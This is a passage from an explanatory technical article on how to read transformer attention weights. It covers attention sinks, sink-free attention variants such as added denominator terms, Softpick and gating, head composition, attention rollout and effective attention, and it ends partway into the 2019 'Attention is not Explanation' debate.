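If the sink gets 95% of the attention, no value vector is longer than 1, and the output is no longer than 0.05, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.105. A head with a strong sink can therefore output almost nothing only if the sink's value vector is short. The second measurement is the rank of the head's outputs, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. In a broadcast, all the outputs are nearly multiples of one vector, so the rank is close to one.

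Fesser and colleagues applied both to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, but without a causal mask. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images, the sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length. The sinks in the deeper layers had values of normal length and outputs with a rank of about one.

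Setting a no-op sink's value to zero had little effect on the model's final description of the image, but giving it an ordinary patch's value or blocking attention to it was disruptive. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed the description a lot. Replacing that value with the sink value from a different image changed the description much less than replacing it with an ordinary value. Most of what broadcast sinks contribute therefore seems to be the same for every image, more like a fixed adjustment than a summary of the picture.

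In a language model, the causal mask prevents the first position from attending to later tokens, so this position can't broadcast information about the rest of the text. It can only supply a vector that depends on the first token itself. A sink at a later punctuation mark or line break could carry information about everything before it.

In the Llama experiment, predictions got worse when the sink's value shrank, which fits the broadcast type better than the no-op type. But Cunningham and Cirone changed all the heads in 29 layers at once, so a minority of broadcasting heads could have caused the damage while most of the others performed no-ops. Finding out how common each type is would require intervening on one head at a time.

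### Dropping the first token

Many analyses leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one again:

p_j = a_j / (1 − a_1)

In the running example, this gives the same shares as masking BOS did, 57.6% for "Anna" and 21.2% each for "met" and "Ben", which are large enough to compare by eye. Without this step, a sink can hide most of what a head does with the text, and a head that looks sharply focused may only be focused on the sink. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Cirone measured an average entropy of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it, equivalent to about 3 and about 14 effective positions.

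Leaving out BOS and rescaling the other weights to sum to 100% hides how much attention the text received. If a head puts 99% of its weight on BOS and 0.6%, 0.2% and 0.2% on three other tokens, the rescaled shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. A head with no weight on BOS and 60%, 20% and 20% on the three tokens would look identical, although its weights on them are 100 times as large. The share on BOS is often the best sign that a head is inactive at a position, so reports should include it alongside the rescaled shares.

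The loss matters most in averages. Suppose a head attends to apostrophes, like the one in Gemma, and only one of ten query positions follows an apostrophe. At that position, the head puts 95% of its attention on the apostrophe and 5% on BOS. At each of the other nine, it puts 99% on BOS and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over ten tokens, including the previous one. If we rescale each row to exclude BOS and then average the rows, the previous token gets 19%. If we instead add up the original weights and divide by the total weight not on BOS, it gets 92%. The first calculation gives each of the nine nearly inactive rows as much influence as the active one. The second, which Vig and Belinkov used for attention to nouns, weights each row by how much attention the head puts on tokens other than BOS.

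The rescaled weights also no longer give the head's actual output, but in the example a vector about three times as long. Recovering the output requires multiplying that vector by 0.39, the share of attention not on BOS, and adding BOS's contribution. If the sink's value affects later layers, as the experiment in Llama suggests, leaving it out omits part of what the head does.

Before dropping the first position, a researcher should also check that it is the only sink. Cunningham and Cirone found several sinks in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. If the text doesn't start with a special token, the first position holds a real word, and dropping it removes any genuine attention to that word. Putting a boundary token in front avoids this. In the small model that Barbero and colleagues trained without a fixed first token, adding one did not noticeably change the sink rate or the loss.

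## Does the reading hold when a model's attention is not standard softmax?

The weights in a standard softmax head must sum to one even when no useful output is needed, which is the usual explanation for attention sinks. Several newer designs allow a small output in another way, some by letting the weights sum to less than one and others by scaling the output afterwards. Their weights look like softmax weights when displayed, but don't always mean the same thing.

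Some well-known open-weight models use these designs. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* that OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 add a learned term to the softmax denominator, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 scale each head's output with a gate. They list Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 as using standard softmax, so models in the same family can differ. Su and colleagues report that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also uses a learned term. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) mention in *Softpick* that Llama 4 uses Nakanishi's rescaling by text length. None of these groups built the models they describe, so a model's released code is a more reliable source.

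The table shows the results of applying several functions to the scores of the running example, which are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The last column gives the total weight if every score falls by 3, a change that has no effect on standard softmax.

| Function | BOS | Anna | met | Ben | Total | Total with scores 3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 | 1 |
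| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 0.564 | 0.207 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 0.376 |
| Softmax with a learned sink score of 2 | 0.379 | 0.139 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.621 | 0.075 |
| Softpick | 0.788 | 0.212 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.612 | 0.483 |
| ReLU, before any scaling | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

### An extra term in the denominator

The simplest change, which Evan Miller proposed in a 2023 blog post, adds 1 to the denominator. With n visible positions, the weight becomes

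a_j = exp(s_j) / (1 + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Attention to Activation* that this is equivalent to adding a key whose dot product with every query is zero. The extra key has no value vector, so its weight adds nothing to the output. In the example, the denominator rises from 12.107 to 13.107, and the extra key gets the remaining 0.076 of the weight.

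In gpt-oss, each head learns a sink score b, and exp(b) replaces the constant. (The constant version is the case b = 0.) Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of the real scores. The total weight on the text is then

T = Z / (Z + exp(b)) = σ(ln Z − b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Ratios between weights don't change, so "Anna" still gets 2.72 times as much as "met". Dividing every weight by T gives back the standard softmax shares, and as Fu and colleagues show, the head's output is the standard weighted average multiplied by T. Here the output is (0.586, 0) instead of (0.634, 0). Two percentages are therefore correct for BOS, 56% of the head's whole weight and 61% of the weight that goes to the text.

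The total also preserves the number that standard softmax discards. A researcher who knows b can recover every score:

s_j = b + ln(a_j / (1 − T))

For BOS, this is log(0.564 / 0.076) = 2. The overall level of the scores has no meaning in a standard head, but here it determines how much the head writes, and training can adjust it. A total of 0.376 instead of 0.924 therefore means that the keys matched less well relative to the head's sink score.

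But the total can be high without a good match, because Z is a sum over positions and grows with the length of the text. If every key scores −3 and b is 0, the total is 0.17 with 4 visible positions and 0.98 with 1,000, so many poor matches together can receive nearly all the weight. The largest recovered score is better evidence than the total that something matched.

The extra term also changes the top-left corner of the attention pattern. The first position's weight on itself is no longer fixed at 1 and instead depends on the score.

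Kaul and colleagues compared two GPT-2-style models with 1.4 billion parameters, one ordinary and one with both the constant and a new training algorithm. The first token got more weight than any other token in 65% of pairs of a query and a head in the ordinary model, and in 3.3% in the other. Su and colleagues cite these figures, which come from the paper's abstract, as a reduction in first-token attention from adding the constant, but the figures don't measure the first token's share of attention. Kaul and colleagues also tested the two changes separately in models with 130 million parameters. The percentage was 53% for the ordinary model, 42% with only the new training algorithm and 2% with only the constant, so the constant was responsible for most of the drop. They report that the constant alone reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. They found no loss of predictive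 performance.

Fu and colleagues argue that an ordinary attention sink has the same effect as the extra term. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a standard head's output is roughly the average over the other tokens, multiplied by 1 − a_1. The equivalence is exact in gpt-oss, where the extra key has no value vector. In an ordinary model, it holds only to the extent that the first token's value vector has little effect, and the evidence on this conflicts. Fu and colleagues report that setting this vector to zero barely affected performance, while Cunningham and Cirone found that predictions got steadily worse as they shrank it in Llama 3.1 8B.

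### Weights with no fixed total

Sigmoid attention applies σ to each score separately, so the weight of "Anna" stays at 0.731 if the score of BOS rises by 1. The weight is a strength rather than a share. Saying that the head puts 73% of its attention on "Anna" would be wrong, because by the same reasoning it puts 88% on BOS, and the two add up to more than 100%. The output is also no longer an average. In the example it is (2.517, 0), about four times as long as the softmax output.

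Dividing each weight by the total gives proportions of 34%, 28%, 19% and 19%. These correctly describe the mixture but not how strongly the head writes it. Unlike softmax shares, they also depend on the overall level of the scores. If every score falls by 3, the share of BOS rises from 34% to 56%.

Gu and colleagues used this division to look for sinks in sigmoid models. In models with one billion parameters, the sink rate was 45% with softmax and 2.5% with sigmoid, though the sigmoid model had a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07). Sigmoid attention removes the need for sinks but doesn't prevent them, because every query position can still give the first token a weight near 1 and the other tokens weights near 0. Su and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that sigmoid attention makes sinks impossible by construction.

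ReLU attention, the design of Ran-Milo's sink-free head, can produce weights above 1, so they can't be read as percentages. A row of zeros, however, clearly means that the head is off.

Zuhri and colleagues designed Softpick as a compromise between ReLU and softmax:

a_j = max(exp(s_j) − 1, 0) / (|exp(s_1) − 1| + … + |exp(s_n) − 1|)

A key with a negative score gets no weight, but it still adds to the denominator. The weights therefore sum to one if no score is negative, to zero if no score is positive, and otherwise to something in between. If every score in the example falls by 1.5, only BOS keeps a positive score, and its weight is 0.25. (Su and colleagues print a different formula for Softpick, which subtracts a threshold from ordinary softmax weights. With that formula, lowering all the scores together would change nothing.)

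The formula makes Softpick weights hard to compare across sequence lengths. If one key scores 5 and 999 others score −5, softmax gives the first key 96% of the attention. Softpick gives it a weight of only 0.13, because each low-scoring key adds almost 1 to the denominator. Dividing by the sum of the weights would turn 0.13 into 100%, since no other key gets any weight. Zuhri and colleagues call the drop in weight underscoring, and suggest it as one reason Softpick did worse in their larger model.

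Zuhri and colleagues trained Softpick models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters and confirmed a sink rate of 0% in both, compared with 63% and 15% for the softmax models of the same sizes. Over 95% of the attention weights were exactly zero. The smaller Softpick model performed about as well as its softmax counterpart, but the larger one scored 68.6% on a set of easy science questions, where softmax scored 72.7%. In 21% of the larger model's heads, the output was nearly zero for at least 95% of tokens. They suspect that these dead heads reduce the model's capacity, and note that the number of dead heads was still falling when training ended.

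### A gate after the weighted average

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps softmax and adds a gate after it. In the simplest version, the head computes a number between 0 and 1 from the residual stream at the query position and multiplies its weighted average by that number. The attention weights still sum to one, so they are still proportions of the average, but the gate can shrink that average to almost nothing. If a head puts 60% of its attention on "Anna" and its gate is at 0.05, the projected value of "Anna" enters the output with a coefficient of 0.03. If another head puts only 10% on "Anna" but its gate is at 0.9, the coefficient is 0.09, three times as large.

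A low gate doesn't by itself prove that a head writes little, because training can compensate with a larger output matrix. The gate is more informative when compared with the same head's gate at other positions. In Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter models, the gate averaged 0.172.

Their most effective version applies a separate gate to each entry of the mixed value vector before the fourth matrix brings the vector back to full width. Such a gate can change the direction of the output as well as its length, so a researcher can't correct the attention weight by multiplying it by a single number. The measures based on projected values still work, but the gate has to be applied to the values first, separately for each query position, because the same key position can supply a different vector to each query.

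Qiu and colleagues tested several gates, and measured the first token's average share of attention with each.

| Gate | Average gate value | First token's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| On the output, one per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| On the output, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| On the values, before mixing | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
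| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

In the last row, a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact, even though it adds the same kind of computation. Gates that respond to the key position, or that all heads share, only partly remove the sink. These results fit the no-op account, in which each head needs a way to switch itself off at particular query positions.

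When the gate is nearly closed, the attention pattern is not very reliable. The gate shrinks both the head's output and the gradient that reaches the attention scores, so training has little influence on the weights at those positions. A row there could put 90% of its weight on one token without any benefit to the model.

A gate may also change which kind of sink remains. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the no-op sinks they could detect but increased the number of broadcast sinks. If this also holds in language models, a dark column in a gated model's attention pattern would be less likely to mean that the head is inactive.

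### Which change removes the sink?

Zuhri and colleagues compared several designs in small models with 340 million parameters, each trained for only 10,000 steps. The sink rates use the threshold of 0.3.

| Design | Sink rate | Weights that are exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 34.9% | 0.2% |
| Softpick without negative scores in the denominator | 25.6% | 60.7% |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 16.4% | 0.1% |
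| Softmax with a learned sink score | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 92.7% |

(The zeros in the softmax rows come from numbers too small for the computer to store.)

The second row separates two properties that Softpick combines. This variant gives poor matches a weight of zero, but its remaining weights sum to one whenever any score is positive. It still has many sinks, so the ability to ignore tokens is not enough to prevent them. Gated attention has few sinks although its weights always sum to one. The designs with few sinks all let the head reduce its output without relying on a particular token.

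One weakness of the comparison is that it applies the same threshold to weights with different totals. Suppose a Softpick head has a total weight of 0.25 in every row after the first and puts all of it on the first token. Over a long text, the head would fall below the threshold even though no other token gets any weight. The examples Zuhri and colleagues display show no such heads, but dividing by the total, as Gu and colleagues did for sigmoid, would have ruled them out more generally. The count Kaul and colleagues used also avoids the problem, since dividing a row by its total doesn't change which token gets the most weight.

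The added constant nearly eliminated the first token's dominance in one study but only halved the sink rate in the other. The studies used different models, amounts of training and measures, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

### Windows and selected positions

In a sliding-window layer, each position can attend only to the most recent w positions, including itself. Softmax operates as usual on those positions, so the weights are proportions of the attention within the window. With a window of three in the running example, "Ben" can't attend to BOS, so "Anna" receives 57.6% of its attention instead of 22.5%, the same as when the program masks BOS.

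A limited attention window also changes the even split. A share of 0.1 at position 10,000 is a thousand times the even split in a layer that attends to the whole text, but only about 13 times in a layer with a window of 128. Many models combine both kinds of layer, so comparing shares between layers requires knowing how many positions each layer could attend to.

Windows also affect sinks. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained with sliding windows, the first token of the text was a sink for every position that could attend to it. Once the window had moved past that token, the oldest token in the window generally didn't become a sink. They saw the same in Mistral-7B. Averaging attention weights over a long text therefore mixes rows that have a sink with rows that don't. With a small enough window, sinks didn't form at all.

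Sparse attention selects positions based on the text instead of a fixed distance, typically using a preliminary score that takes little compute. It then applies softmax to only the selected positions. If a layer selected only BOS and "Anna", their shares would be 73% and 27%. The shares of "met" and "Ben" would be zero, although both might have scored close to the cutoff.

A weight of zero can have several causes. In a window layer, the position may have been too far away for the head to compare it. In a sparse layer, other positions may have ranked higher. In Softpick, the score was zero or negative. Only the Softpick zero reflects the head's own comparison of that key with the query.

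### Linear attention and state-space layers

Linear attention replaces the exponential of a score with a dot product of two transformed vectors, φ(q_i) · φ(k_j), where φ is a fixed or learned function. The layer can then combine each transformed key with its value once and add the result to a running summary of fixed size. It applies later queries to this summary, so it never computes a separate weight for each earlier position.

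A researcher can still compute the implied weights afterwards, but whether they are proportions depends on φ. If all its entries are positive, the products are positive too, and dividing each product by their sum gives proportions. Gu and colleagues trained a model of this kind. It predicted text less well than the softmax model, and 54% of its heads had sinks, compared with 18% for softmax. Linear attention therefore doesn't remove sinks if it keeps positive weights with a fixed total.

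Other choices of φ allow negative products. If the four products in the example were 2, 1, −1 and −1, their sum would be 1, and the "shares" would be 200%, 100%, −100% and −100%. To measure sinks in such models, Gu and colleagues took absolute values before dividing, which here gives 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. These percentages are a reasonable measure of size, but they don't show that the layer subtracts the values of "met" and "Ben".

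State-space layers also keep a summary of fixed size. At each token, part of the old summary fades and the layer adds new information. There is no softmax, and therefore no attention pattern. It is sometimes possible to calculate how much of an earlier token's contribution remains. For example, if a layer keeps 90% of its summary at each step, 35% of the contribution remains after ten steps. These coefficients don't sum to a fixed total, and a token's coefficient can be high just because the token is recent. If a model combines state-space layers with softmax layers, its attention patterns omit the information that the state-space layers move between positions.

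### Checking a displayed weight

A row of attention weights can sum to one and still mislead, because display software may have divided the weights by their total or recomputed them from the queries and keys with the standard formula. In a head with the added constant, either method would show 61% for BOS, although the head multiplies the value of BOS by 0.564. A gate on the output doesn't show up in the row.

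A more reliable test is to multiply each displayed weight by its projected value, add up the results, and compare the sum with the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. For the head with the added constant, the sum is (0.634, 0), but the head adds (0.586, 0). The ratio of the second to the first, 0.924, is the total of the head's actual weights, which is missing from the display. A single gate per head would also change only the vector's length, while a gate for each entry would usually change its direction too.

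If the reconstruction matches, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one, they are proportions in the same sense as in standard softmax. The test doesn't show how many positions the head could attend to, so the researcher also has to look up the layer's window or selection rule before judging whether a share is large.

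## Does attending to a position mean using the word at that position?

In the first layer, attending to a position usually means using the word there, because the residual stream at each position holds only the token's embedding and, in some models, information about its position. From the second layer on, the vector at a position also holds any information that earlier heads copied there. A head that attends to "met" may therefore be using information that an earlier head copied there from "Anna", and the attention pattern doesn't show whether it is.

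### The Ivory Coast case

Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, in a text about a trip to Zambia that mentions one other country, Ivory Coast. At the token "Ivory", a head in the middle layers puts 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", though nothing about the word "a" explains this.

This is the head that attended from countries to foreign cities in the test sentences described earlier. Luger and colleagues subtracted the average query and the average key, then compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities. A country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. The head gives low scores to a country's own cities, and softmax then shifts their share of attention to the remaining tokens, so the head doesn't seem to select foreign cities directly.

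To explain the attention to "a", they split the score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent recognisable concepts. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The only Zambia-related token earlier in the text was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes, at "a", the same Zambian features that the later head's keys respond to.

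They then replaced Ivory Coast with other places and measured the weight on "a" again. The last column shows how much each replacement changed the lead of "a" over the competing keys, calculated from the weights as in the discussion of context length.

| Place at the query position | Weight on "a" | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 | – |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 | −2.9 |
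| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 | −4.1 |
| Zambia | 0.08 | −4.3 |

The causal mask makes this a clean comparison. The country comes after "a", so replacing it changed the query but not what "a" held.

The low weights for Zambia and Lusaka fit the idea that the head gives low scores to things that belong together. But two-thirds of the drop in lead also occurs with a typical third country, which has no special connection to Zambia, so the Zambian feature doesn't explain why Ivory Coast attends to "a" so much more strongly than most of Africa does. A more direct test of the explanation would be to block the earlier head's attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" and check whether "Ivory" still attends to "a".

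Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. Some of the texts the head responds to aren't about places, and in others it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. In the test sentences, a country attended to the city that didn't fit, but here the attention comes from the country that doesn't fit. They think both are cases of a broader behaviour.

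### How heads build on earlier heads

A later head can use an earlier head's output in its query, its key or its value. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* calls these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. The first two affect where the later head attends, and V-composition affects what it copies. The Ivory Coast case is K-composition, because the borrowed Zambian information is in the key.

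With K-composition, a head may still copy the word at the position it attends to. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that some heads first move information from "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. Later heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names, especially those of aunts or uncles, and copy "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from only the keys of these later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In this case, the heads do use the word "Sally", but they find it with information from "Aunt".

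With V-composition, even the information a head copies from a position can come from an earlier position. Kamath and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. They hypothesized that an earlier head copies "B" to the position of "1945", where a later head picks it up. The later head's attention pattern would then show attention to "1945" although the head was copying the letter. Their experiments supported the part of the hypothesis about how the later head comes to attend to "1945", which involves a "correct answer" feature at that position.

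Researchers can sometimes trace such a chain by hand, as Luger and colleagues did, but the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, information can pass through any of 12 heads or skip them all. Those 13 choices per layer give about 23 trillion combinations over 12 layers, not counting the different positions the information could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the residual stream in terms of features after every layer, so each link they study passes through only one layer of heads.

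### How much of the word is left?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether the vector at a position in BERT can still be used to identify the original token there. They trained a linear map to recover the token's original embedding from that vector, and counted a success when the result was closer to the right token's embedding than to that of any other token in the same text. In the last layer, this worked for 93% of tokens.

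They then measured how sensitive each vector was to small changes in each input token, and expressed each sensitivity as a share of the vector's total. The median share for the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of vectors were more sensitive to another token than to the one at their own position.

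The two results are compatible, because a token only has to leave a recognisable trace to be recovered. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would give each token about 1.7%, and 10.7% is about six times that. A weight in a late layer of BERT therefore refers to a position whose word can usually still be recovered, but the vector there depends mostly on context. The figures may differ for a language model like GPT-2, because BERT learns to fill in the word at a position, while GPT-2 has to use the vector at that position to predict the next word.

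### Attention rollout

If shares in later layers belong to mixtures, one could try to trace them back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple method called attention rollout. Let X stand for the vectors at all positions and W for a layer's attention pattern, averaged over its heads. If we ignore everything except the weights, the layer adds WX to X, which gives (I + W)X, where I is the table in which every position attends only to itself. The rows of I + W sum to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

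R = ½ I + ½ W

If half of each position's new vector comes from the old vector at the same position and half from attention, a table for each layer can show what share of each new vector comes from each old one. Multiplying these tables across layers traces every route back to the input tokens. This multiplies the shares along each route and adds the results for different routes.

A hypothetical two-layer model processes a text with three tokens. In layer 1, position 2 gives 0.9 of its attention to position 1 and 0.1 to itself, and position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 gives all its attention to position 2.

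| Position and layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 after layer 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Position 3 after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 3 after layer 2 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.5 |

In this example, position 2 gives 0.9 of its attention to token 1 and 0.1 to itself in layer 1, and position 3 gives all of its attention to position 2 in layer 2. Attention rollout assumes that each position keeps half of its content at every layer and takes the other half through attention. After layer 1, position 2 therefore has 0.45 from token 1 and 0.55 from token 2. In layer 2, position 3 takes half of its content from position 2, so it gets 0.225 from token 1 and 0.275 from token 2. According to rollout, 45% of what position 3 takes from position 2 began as token 1, even though the layer 2 pattern shows all of the attention on position 2.

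Rollout assumes that a position's share of the attention equals its share of the head's output, which is wrong when projected values differ. A head also copies only the part of a vector that its value matrix picks out. In the example, the layer-2 head might copy information about token 2 from position 2 but nothing that came from token 1, and rollout would still assign 0.225 to token 1.

Fixing the residual stream's share at half matters just as much. If attention supplied 10% of each new vector instead of 50%, the shares for position 3 would be 0.009, 0.091 and 0.9. Token 1 loses the most because its information has to pass through attention twice.

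Rollout also leaves out the MLPs, which can strengthen, erase or combine the information at a position. It follows only the information that heads copy, so it can't represent K-composition. In the Ivory Coast text, it would trace a route from "Ivory" through "a" to "chikumbuso", as if the head had copied Zambian information to "Ivory". The evidence from Luger and colleagues shows only that this information helped attract the head's attention.

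Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model, without a causal mask, that predicted whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a token for "unknown" and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The average rank correlation between ordinary attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third, as one would expect if a position quickly stops representing the word there. In the last layer it was 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout. They also tested a smaller relative of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of reviews, comparing both methods with the model's sensitivity to each word. There the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for ordinary weights.

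### Does rollout work for language models?

Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias rollout towards early tokens, and that one should first correct for the number of positions each query can attend to. In the four-token example, two layers are enough to produce this bias. If both layers split their attention evenly and we ignore the residual stream, rollout assigns 52% of the last position's attention to the first token, 27% to the second, 15% to the third and 6% to the last.

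*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the general formula for such heads in a long text. After H layers, the density of influence at a point x, measured as a fraction of the way through the text, is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

The first tenth of the text gets 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two, 60% with three and 97% with six. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that influence also shifts towards the start when heads give some tokens more weight than others. As depth grows, what each position holds converges exponentially towards the first token.

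Real models don't behave this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout with measured influence, defined as the sensitivity of the predicted token's probability to each input embedding, in ten language models on three collections of text. Measured influence was often highest at the beginning and end of the text and lower in between. To match it, the shares from rollout without a residual stream would have to move by 62% of the text's length, on average. Rollout with the fixed half was hardly better, at 60%.

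They then replaced the half with a number λ, measured separately for each layer, for the share of the new vector that attention supplies:

λ = (|new vector| + |attention output| − |old vector|) / (2 |new vector|)

Each length here is calculated over all the positions in a text together. If the old vector has length 10 and attention adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, λ is about 0.05. The difference between a λ of 0.05 and a λ of 0.5 compounds over layers. In a 36-layer model with λ at 0.05 throughout, about 16% of a position's share never leaves the residual stream, so at least that much stays with its own token. With λ at 0.5, the part that never leaves is about one part in 69 billion. Using measured values of λ reduced the average distance from 0.60 to 0.09.

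This is strong evidence against the fixed half, but it doesn't show that the corrected rollout can identify the words a model used in a particular text. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared profiles averaged over many texts. For five of the models, they removed the content of the words from the attention scores and kept only the effect of position. For the other five, they replaced the weights with distance-based shares like those of Ferrando and colleagues. They say they are studying position bias, which they distinguish from explaining individual inputs.

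Rollout does much worse on individual inputs. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B 350 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer. They scored several methods on how well they ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage, with 1 as a perfect score. Rollout got 0.147, barely more than the 0.113 of random rankings, while a gradient-based method got 0.565. *AtMan* (2023), an earlier study of decoder models, also found rollout far behind its own method on question answering, with an average precision of 23.1 against 73.7.

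A method that Lan and colleagues built from attention weights alone got the best score in the comparison, 0.601. For each token, it takes the largest weight that any head in each layer gives from the current position directly to that token's position. It raises the small weights so that a single layer can't eliminate a token, then multiplies the weights across layers. The method treats every position as if it still held its own word, without tracing where the information there came from. It scored much higher than rollout, which suggests that rollout's averaging and accumulation lowered its score more than its tracing raised it. The task also suits the simpler method, because the model can answer by repeating words from the passage. A different method could do better on a task that depended on information moved to an unrelated token, like the Zambian features at "a".

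In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) try to fix the weakness of averaging over heads by treating each head's weights as a separate clue. They remove parts of the context, observe how the model's output changes, and learn from this how much each head's attention should count. They report that their method is about as reliable as methods that need many removals for every new text.

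Some users of rollout now make weaker claims about it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) specifies that its terms "information flow" and "influence" refer to what rollout calculates, not exactly how the model's vectors change.

### Different weights, same output

Even if we know what every position holds, many other sets of weights may produce the same head output. In the running example, if the weights were 0.298, 0.137, 0.283 and 0.283 instead of 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 and 0.083, attention would shift from BOS and "Anna" to "met" and "Ben". The changes cancel, so the output would still be (0.634, 0) and no later layer would be affected.

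Brunner and colleagues proved that alternatives like this generally exist when there are at least two more visible positions than entries in a value vector. The example meets this threshold, with four positions and two entries. A head whose value vectors have 64 entries reaches it at 66 positions, about the length of a short paragraph.

Their proof is based on the values and doesn't show that the head could produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the head must compute its weights from queries and keys. If these have 64 entries each, the table of scores for a whole text can have a rank of at most 64. They sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 random alternative attention patterns for each. Every pattern required scores of a higher rank than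 the head could produce. The weights are therefore harder to replace than the original proof suggests. But the head might still be able to produce alternatives that the random patterns missed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights need not be unique.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. The result, which they call "effective attention," is the smallest set of coefficients, measured by the sum of their squares, that produces the same output from the same projected values.

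| Coefficients | BOS | Anna | met | Ben | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | (0.634, 0) |
| Alternative weights | 0.298 | 0.137 | 0.283 | 0.283 | (0.634, 0) |
| Effective attention | −0.013 | 0.199 | 0.033 | 0.033 | (0.634, 0) |

Under effective attention, the coefficient on BOS drops from the largest to almost zero. Similarly, in BERT, the peak in attention to the separator token in the middle layers disappeared. Effective attention can be negative and doesn't have to sum to one, so its coefficients aren't shares of the head's attention.

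The head did compute the original weights, and they still correctly describe how it mixed the values. But because alternative weights can produce the same output, a difference between two attention patterns doesn't imply a difference in the head's output. If a head puts 61% of its attention on BOS in one text and 30% in another, its output could be the same in both.

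## Does a large share mean that the token mattered to the prediction?

A token matters to a prediction if the prediction would have been different without it. Even a large change in an attention pattern can leave a head's output the same, so an attention share alone isn't enough to tell whether the token mattered. In 2019 researchers disagreed about how much evidence these shares provide in models simpler than today's transformers.

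### The 2019 debate

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In most of the experiments, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model computed its answer from that average. Researchers often explained such answers by highlighting the words with the largest weights.

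Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output when the word is deleted. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the fraction of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

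| Attention compared with | Model | Average τ, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | BiLSTM | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| Gradient | Simple averaging model | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Leave-one-out | BiLSTM | 0.05 to 0.44 |

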